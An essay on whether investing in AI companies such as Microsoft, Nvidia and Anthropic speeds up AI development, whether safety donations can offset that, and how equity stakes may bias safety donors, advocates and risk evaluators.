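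AshL replied in 2026 that even the richest technology companies were now borrowing to build data centres, so a higher share price could help them borrow and spend more. Later evidence from the bond market strengthens this argument. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In October, Microsoft prepared to raise about $25 billion in its first US investment-grade bond sale for more than nine years, according to Azhar's *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026).

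These figures show that the companies no longer pay for everything out of cash, but not that share prices determine how much they borrow. *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (金融界, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, so the bonds would cover only about 15%. Microsoft also has the highest possible credit rating, and lenders care more about its profits than about small movements in its share price.

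The same fall in share price is more likely to restrict building plans at a weaker borrower such as Oracle than at Microsoft. Insuring debt against default cost about 2.75% a year for Oracle and 1.16% for Meta, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). Mowshowitz's distinction still makes sense, but fewer companies now count as cash-rich.

### What does selling $300,000 of Microsoft achieve?

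In 2023, when Microsoft's shares cost about $300, a LessWrong commenter tried to estimate how much buying shares speeds up AI development through the company's borrowing. The commenter left out share issuance and staff pay because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | The sale lowers the price for one month | 1 cent |
| Interest rate | 2% now, rising steadily to 4% if the price fell to $100 | 0.0001 points higher |
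| Interest bill | $60 billion of debt | $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month |
| AI spending | AI receives $5 billion of Microsoft's $50 billion annual spending | $500 less |

The pass-through is $500 ÷ $300,000, or about 0.17%. The commenter described the model as incredibly crude, and most of its inputs are guesses.

The price assumption is reasonable, though it looks strange. Microsoft has about 7.4 billion shares, so a 1-cent fall takes $74 million off its value, almost 250 times the amount sold. Under the $1-for-$1 rule, the price would fall by only 0.004 cents, but it might stay down for years. If it stayed down for about 20 years, the effect on interest payments would be the same as in the commenter's version.

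The debt and AI figures are out of date. Suppose Microsoft adds the new $25 billion to its $60 billion of debt, and all of the extra interest, rather than a tenth, comes out of AI spending. The same sale then cuts AI spending by about $7,100, a pass-through of 2.4%. If Microsoft instead borrowed enough to cover all $170 billion of its capital spending, the cut would be about $19,200, or 6.4%.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of capital. Managers might drop some projects if the share price falls, which would reduce spending by much more than the extra interest would. If Microsoft is worth about $3 trillion, selling $300,000 of its shares lowers its value by one part in ten million under the $1-for-$1 rule. If managers cut the $170 billion of capital spending in the same proportion, AI spending falls by $17,000 a year. A cut one-tenth as large, or $1,700 a year, seems more likely,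 since the business itself is no less profitable. If the lower price lasts for ten years, the smaller cut would add up to about 6% of the sale and the full cut to 57%.

The pass-through for Microsoft could be a fraction of a percent or, on extreme assumptions, more than half. A few percent seems a reasonable guess. At 6%, selling $10,000 of Microsoft shares would reduce AI spending by a total of $600 over a decade.

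Customers also fund AI. Another commenter in the thread argued that buying a computer helps Nvidia more directly than owning its shares. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription brings an AI company $240 a year. If the company spends all of it on AI, the subscriber adds as much to AI spending in one year as someone who buys $4,000 of shares, assuming 6% of the share purchase passes through to AI spending.

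### Buying shares from the company itself

Even when the company receives the money, as in a private funding round or a public offering, an investor adds less to its funding than she pays if someone else would have bought the same shares. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because plenty of other investors will step in. Funding a project that others have rejected makes a much bigger difference.

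Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day of trading, which suggests that more people wanted them at the offer price than could get them. A small investor who chose not to buy in the offering therefore probably cost Anthropic almost nothing. Large investors can influence the offer price, though, and a 1% higher price would have brought the company another $813 million. An investor in an early private round can matter even more if few others are willing to take the risk, so Anthropic's first backers had far more influence than people who buy its shares today.

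### Can donations make up for the harm?

One reply to AshL accepted that buying shares speeds up AI and argued that investors should buy them anyway and donate the extra profit. Its example was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The commenter, who works there, reasoned as follows:

- Nvidia will spend about $2 trillion on the AI build-out over the next couple of years, or $1 trillion if there is a pause.
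- METR has at least a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause if AI looks unacceptably dangerous, and would deserve 10% of the credit. Its expected effect is 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion, or $2.5 billion less AI spending.
- Another $50 million might double that effect, so each dollar donated prevents $50 of AI spending.
- Buying $5 billion of Nvidia shares adds $2.5 billion of AI spending, if half the money reaches the build-out.

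A $50 million donation, or 1% of the investment, would therefore offset the purchase. If Nvidia beats the alternative by more than 1% in total and the investor donates the difference, her donation will more than offset the purchase.

The 50% pass-through is generous to AshL, at 300 times the original Microsoft estimate and near the top of the range above. The donation's effect is much less certain. The 2.5% applies only if AI looks unacceptably dangerous, but the calculation leaves out the chance of that happening. If the chance is one in five, each donated dollar prevents $10 of AI spending instead of $50.

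| Pass-through | Needed if $1 donated prevents $50 of AI spending | If it prevents $10 | If it prevents $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | $0.03 | $0.17 | $1.67 |
| 6% | $1.20 | $6 | $60 |
| 50% | $10 | $50 | $500 |

The table shows how much an investor must donate to offset $1,000 of AI shares. At a pass-through of 6%, she needs $60 of extra profit even if each dollar she donates prevents only one dollar of AI spending.

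But there may be no extra profit. The reply relied on Nvidia having beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over five years, which would have earned $25 billion more than the index on a $5 billion investment. If Nvidia is now fairly priced, its expected extra return is only a reward for taking more risk. AI companies as a group can't repeat that record against the index, because they already make up almost half of it. Also, an investor who would have donated the same amount anyway can't count the donation as an offset.

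AshL objected that AI companies can spend money on influence too. Each dollar spent lobbying against a pause might add $20 of expected AI spending, and companies can also pay for media campaigns that make them look safe. If Nvidia spent 1% of the extra $2.5 billion on such lobbying, the harm would rise to about $3 billion and the donation needed to offset it to $60 million. If it spent 10%, the donation would have to be about $145 million, or 2.9% of the investment. An offset would therefore cost more but still be possible, unless companies put much of their extra money into politics.

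Some people doubt that safety donations help. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has made matters slightly worse because researchers have published ideas that AI developers can use but haven't come much closer to a solution. An investor who agrees can't offset any harm from her shares by funding that research, however large her profits. But the commenter did not object to funding public campaigns about the danger or lobbying for a shutdown.

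### Which other assets speed up AI less?

AshL also looked for investments that would do well if AI keeps advancing but wouldn't speed it up, and sorted the main types of asset by their likely effect on AI development. AshL estimated only the direction of each effect, not its size.

| Asset | Likely effect on AI, according to AshL |
|---|---|
| Shares in AI, chip, energy and mining companies | Speed it up |
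| Corporate bonds | Some directly fund data centres |
| S&P 500 fund | Speeds it up, with about 30% in AI companies |
| Funds of small US companies or European companies | Speed it up less |
| Government bonds | Small effect, probably largest for US bonds |
| Homes | No effect |
| Farmland suitable for data centres | Slows it slightly by raising the price of land |
| Physical metals that AI hardware needs | May slow it by raising costs |
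| Bitcoin | Slows it in the short run |

Corporate bonds deserve more attention than they usually get in this debate, because buyers of new bonds lend directly to the company. The Bank of England's figure for bond sales by the largest cloud companies, $305 billion, is about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond sales. A fund that bought new investment-grade bonds in proportion to sales would lend these companies about $800 of every $10,000 invested.

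Bitcoin slows AI because its miners compete with data centres for electricity, sites and hardware. Over a longer period, the miners' demand could speed AI up by funding more chip factories.

Among metals, AshL favoured gallium, germanium and indium, which mines produce as by-products of other metals. A higher gallium price barely increases supply, because miners base their output on the price of the main metal. The higher price may not slow AI much either, since raw metals are a small part of an AI chip's cost. Buying gold might even speed up AI, because a higher gold price encourages mining that also produces the scarcer metals AI hardware needs.

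## Does owning AI shares bias the owner or make them complicit?

Even if buying AI shares barely speeds up AI, owning them may change what the owner believes, says and does about it. Todd's *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024) pointed out that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. In the comments, EA Forum user Greg Colbourn replied "Divest!" and compared these donors to climate donors who invest in oil companies. He considered this conflict of interest the main reason to sell.

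Colbourn imagined how such a donor might reason. She gives to AI safety, but not enough to hurt the companies she owns shares in. She plans to sell her shares and donate the money once the price stops rising. She expects transformative AI in the 2030s because that is when she expects to be rich. She would support a pause if she thought it possible and could first sell her Anthropic stake for ten times its current value.

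Another user, Michael St. Jules, suggested holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity. Colbourn answered that the owner would no longer gain personally but would still want to give away a billion dollars, and stopping AI development might prevent that.

St. Jules then asked how much harm the bias would do compared with the donations lost by selling, since Nvidia's shares had tripled in a year. Colbourn replied that if the bias stops enough people from acting in time, everyone dies and the billions are useless. He also thought donors could find good returns elsewhere. Most of his own wealth was in cryptocurrency and start-ups. St. Jules considered cryptocurrency riskier than Nvidia and thought investors had to judge start-ups one by one.

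Todd was "pretty worried" about bias and about advocates losing credibility. But he thought AI shares might beat the index tenfold, and doubted that the drawbacks could make a donor's money ten times less useful. He still felt uneasy about it.

His comparison looks much closer with the smaller gains now available. If AI shares leave a donor with A times as much money as the alternative, the investment is a mistake only if the bias destroys more than 1 − 1/A of that money's value. That threshold is 90% for a tenfold gain, but only 21% for the investor who tilts to 70% AI and ends up 27% ahead of the index. A donor could lose that much by giving a few years too late. Someone who advises governments on AI has even more reason to worry, because the bias could also distort her work, which may matter far more than her donations.

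Colbourn and St. Jules also disagreed about index funds. Colbourn thought they were neutral enough, because nobody can separate themselves completely from society. Colbourn compared people who own them to a vegan who accepts mail from a non-vegan delivery person. St. Jules said a neutral investor would avoid AI companies, and might even short them to offset other gains from AI.

St. Jules is right about the financial incentive. If a pause halved the value of Bianco's 41 AI-related companies and left other shares unchanged, someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $24,300, while someone with 70% of the same sum in those companies would lose $35,000. The index-fund holder therefore already has most of the AI investor's incentive to oppose a pause, though she may think about it less because she didn't choose the AI shares herself.

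Habryka raised a similar worry in *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*. He had been urging friends at AI companies to get rid of their equity because it interfered with clear thinking, though less than the companies' social environment did. He suspected a large holding in Google or Nvidia has a similar effect, which weakens as the money is spread across more investments. Mowshowitz was not worried about himself, because his shares were at best a small hedge, but he saw a possible problem for someone with a lot of private OpenAI stock.

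### Can a small stake change someone's mind?

The cleanest test would be to give AI shares to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' views on pausing AI development. The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo ran a similar experiment on a different political question. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters small portfolios of Israeli or Palestinian assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters shifted towards parties that favoured the peace process. They had no direct financial reason to do so, since one vote could not affect the value of their investments, but trading had made them more aware of what conflict costs the economy.

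So even a small hedge like Mowshowitz's might matter, because following a share price draws attention to whatever moves it. An AI shareholder may think more about the downsides of a pause in AI development. But someone who has studied AI risk for years and rarely checks her portfolio is probably harder to influence than an ordinary voter who trades every week. Following AI more closely could also make a shareholder more worried about it.

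A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues suggests that taking a side biases people more if they do it before seeing the evidence. Pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, read the same evidence and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants' when students knew their side before reading, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned it afterwards.

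Owning shares therefore seems to bias people mostly while they are taking in new evidence. A donor who worked out her views on AI before buying shares has some protection, but the shares can still bias how she reads anything published afterward.

### Staff who decide whether a model is safe

The financial stakes are much larger inside AI companies. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl pointed out that nearly all staff, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so the people responsible for raising the alarm could lose huge sums if they do. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

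*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. If a safety warning caused a fall of the same size, an evaluator with $5 million of shares would lose $425,000. An evaluator paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing directly, although she might still fear for her job.

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity.

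Carlsmith agreed that equity created a real conflict of interest. It could bias a safety evaluation, or tempt someone to do what is best for shareholders even when they know it isn't best for the world. But he decided to accept the equity for now because he could donate some of the money, and it would also give him security, help his family and let him fund his own projects. He promised to keep reconsidering the decision as his role changed.

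An equal amount of cash would provide most of those benefits, so they are not an argument against Scholl's policy. But they do explain why an employee acting alone might keep their equity when the company offers nothing in its place. Carlsmith noted that if safety staff felt pressure to accept much lower pay, strong researchers might work on making AI more capable instead.

Another Anthropic employee said they had never noticed equity affecting their judgment when they argued for commercially costly decisions. A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Babcock's study supports the reply, since the students in it misjudged the case even when they were paid to be accurate. Others in the discussion thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing biases people more than equity does. One participant thought equity could be useful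 inside a company, where a colleague who says "this will cost me too" may be more persuasive, but that it is better to have no stake when speaking in public.

Anthropic's founders have the most at stake. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven of them would keep about $4 billion each on average. They will also largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With the employees' support, they can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission.

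In 2023, Habryka considered starting a fund to buy safety researchers' equity, so that they could stop a project or blow the whistle without ruining their finances. He expected company rules against hedging to get in the way. Anthropic's listing makes a simpler solution possible, because the company could have its risk evaluators sell shares as soon as they receive them. This could start only after the initial restrictions on selling end, which takes up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders.

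### Anthropic's money and its critics

Charities and advocates who own no AI shares can still have a conflict of interest if they hope for donations from people who do. Before the listing, an estimate on the EA Forum put the Anthropic equity held by people aligned with effective altruism at $5 billion to more than $30 billion. The sums now on offer are much larger, though nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

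| Source | Estimated value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Up to $3 for each $1 pledged |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding |

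An EA Forum user warned that such wealth could lead effective altruists to go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly or shape policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Charities might censor themselves even if no donor would have punished them for speaking out. Grantmakers might stop recommending campaigns for a pause because their AI-industry clients would dislike it. Policymakers who learned about the money would have reason to discount whatever the movement said about AI.

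Canelakes reports that Anthropic, in its filing with the US securities regulator, describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. A charity that hopes to be chosen therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with them for years.

According to the filing, charitable money also depends on the share price. At the $83 offer price, the Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. If the price rises by 50%, the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund, which would bring it to about $148 billion. A charity that expects a fixed percentage of the fund would then get more than twice as much.

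Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build more powerful AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many safety advocates want to ban this practice. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), pressure to deliver profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity first, and the filing leaves the company some flexibility.

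So far, the money at stake has not stopped critics from speaking out. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that prominent safety figures openly broke with the company before the listing. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

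But quiet grantees are harder to count than loud critics. Medicine offers better evidence of how funding affects conclusions, because researchers can compare many studies. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies were about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without industry sponsorship. Drug companies often design the studies they pay for, so the effect on an independent AI safety charity may be smaller. It could also be larger, because medical researchers have to report measured outcomes, while someone writing about AI risk has more room to shade her judgment.

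### Tallinn, Wei Dai and Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, both had the chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tallinn invested and Wei Dai declined. They later compared their reasons on LessWrong.

Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. His donations also grow with his wealth.

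Wei Dai chose not to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. Wei Dai also wanted to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour, and to avoid personal involvement in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He would have had no say in how the company was run, because the manager of the investment vehicle would have held the voting rights.

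Tallinn conceded that his critics have a point if investors should choose a policy for everyone in a similar position. Suppose 20 safety-minded investors each believe that someone else would supply the money if they didn't. All 20 invest, and their names help the company recruit researchers it would not otherwise have attracted. An investor choosing for the whole group would consider the effect of all 20 endorsements rather than only her own. Functional decision theory supports this kind of reasoning when people's decisions come from the same thought process.

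Wei Dai did not rely on this argument, although it favoured his choice. He thinks human decisions depend on too many personal differences, such as attitudes to risk and trust in particular people, to be linked in this way. The only people who decide as he does may be copies of himself in other possible universes. He preferred to rely on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

Another limit of the argument is that venture capitalists who do not worry about AI risk would not follow the policy, so they could still supply the money. They could not supply the approval of people known for worrying about AI risk, however. Investors can also influence each other by setting a public example, which does not depend on any special decision theory. Colbourn pointed to divestment from apartheid South Africa, which he believes snowballed until it had a large economic effect.

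Another LessWrong user told Wei Dai that he could have invested while saying publicly that the investment was not an endorsement. One reply was that companies tend to exclude critics from later funding rounds, and that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because safety people seemed to approve of the company. Tallinn finds it plausible that investors like him helped with early recruitment, but isn't sure.

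Declining to invest in Anthropic's first round meant giving up a large potential gain. The round valued the company at $1 billion, and it listed at $1.5 trillion. A $100,000 stake could have grown to as much as $150 million, or $75 million if later share sales had halved the investor's percentage. Tallinn's argument is therefore strong for an investor who actually gives the money away and whose name means little to potential recruits, but weaker for a well-known safety advocate. Neither side's argument about endorsement applies to someone who buys a few listed shares today, because nobody will join Anthropic because she owns them.

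### Profiting from a risk without causing it

If investing is wrong because it causes harm, how wrong it is depends on how much harm it causes. An investor who buys $1,000 of existing Microsoft shares causes little harm, and she can try to make up for it with a donation. But some people would object even if her purchase had no effect. One EA Forum user called it "altruistically very bad" to buy shares because you expect the company to profit by risking the end of the world.

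Some investors buy life insurance policies from terminally ill people and earn a higher return if the seller dies sooner. They do not hasten the death, and the seller gets money when she needs it. Many people still find the trade distasteful because it gives the investor a reason to hope the seller dies soon. AI shares can have a similar effect. Another EA Forum user admitted feeling happier when their brokerage account rises 3% than when they hear that AI will take much longer to arrive.

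The objection to profiting from AI risk is strongest against someone who buys AI shares because of the danger and keeps the profit. A mission hedger who donates all the profit to preventing the outcome that produced it gains nothing personally. Index-fund savers did not choose their shares because of the risk, so the objection barely applies to them. But someone who thinks profiting from a grave risk is always wrong would still object to a hedger who donates the profit, however much harm the donation prevents.

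### Which safeguards help?

Disclosure is easy and lets other people judge an advocate's motives, but it may not improve her advice. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers earned more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Advocates who deal with the same people for years have a reputation to protect, so disclosure may work better for them. One proposal on the EA Forum was for charities to publish and cap the percentage of their funding that comes from people with large AI holdings.

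A grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares and has to decide on a grant to one of the company's critics can recuse herself and leave the decision to a colleague. But recusal doesn't help someone whose whole job is to judge how dangerous AI is. Selling the shares, or taking pay in cash instead of shares, is a better option for her.

Donor-advised funds stop the owner from spending the money on herself, but they have no annual payout requirement, so she can keep waiting for a higher share price. She may also still want the price to rise so that she can give more away.

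Switching funds is an easy way to remove much of the stake. St. Jules mentioned SPXT, which holds the S&P 500 without its technology companies. It excludes Microsoft, Apple and the chipmakers but still includes Amazon, Meta, Google and Tesla. An equal-weighted S&P 500 fund puts about 0.2% in each company, so Bianco's 41 companies make up about 8% of it, compared with almost half of the ordinary fund.

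A donor who keeps putting off selling can commit to a fixed schedule. If she sells a tenth of her original holding every three months, whatever the price, she will have sold everything in two and a half years. She has to give someone else control of the sales, or she can change her mind when the price is rising. The schedule also works against mission hedging, because her shares are sold whether or not AI has sped up. A hedger could instead commit to selling and donating a set fraction each time the shares double, which would free up money during a boom without requiring her to decide when the boom is over.
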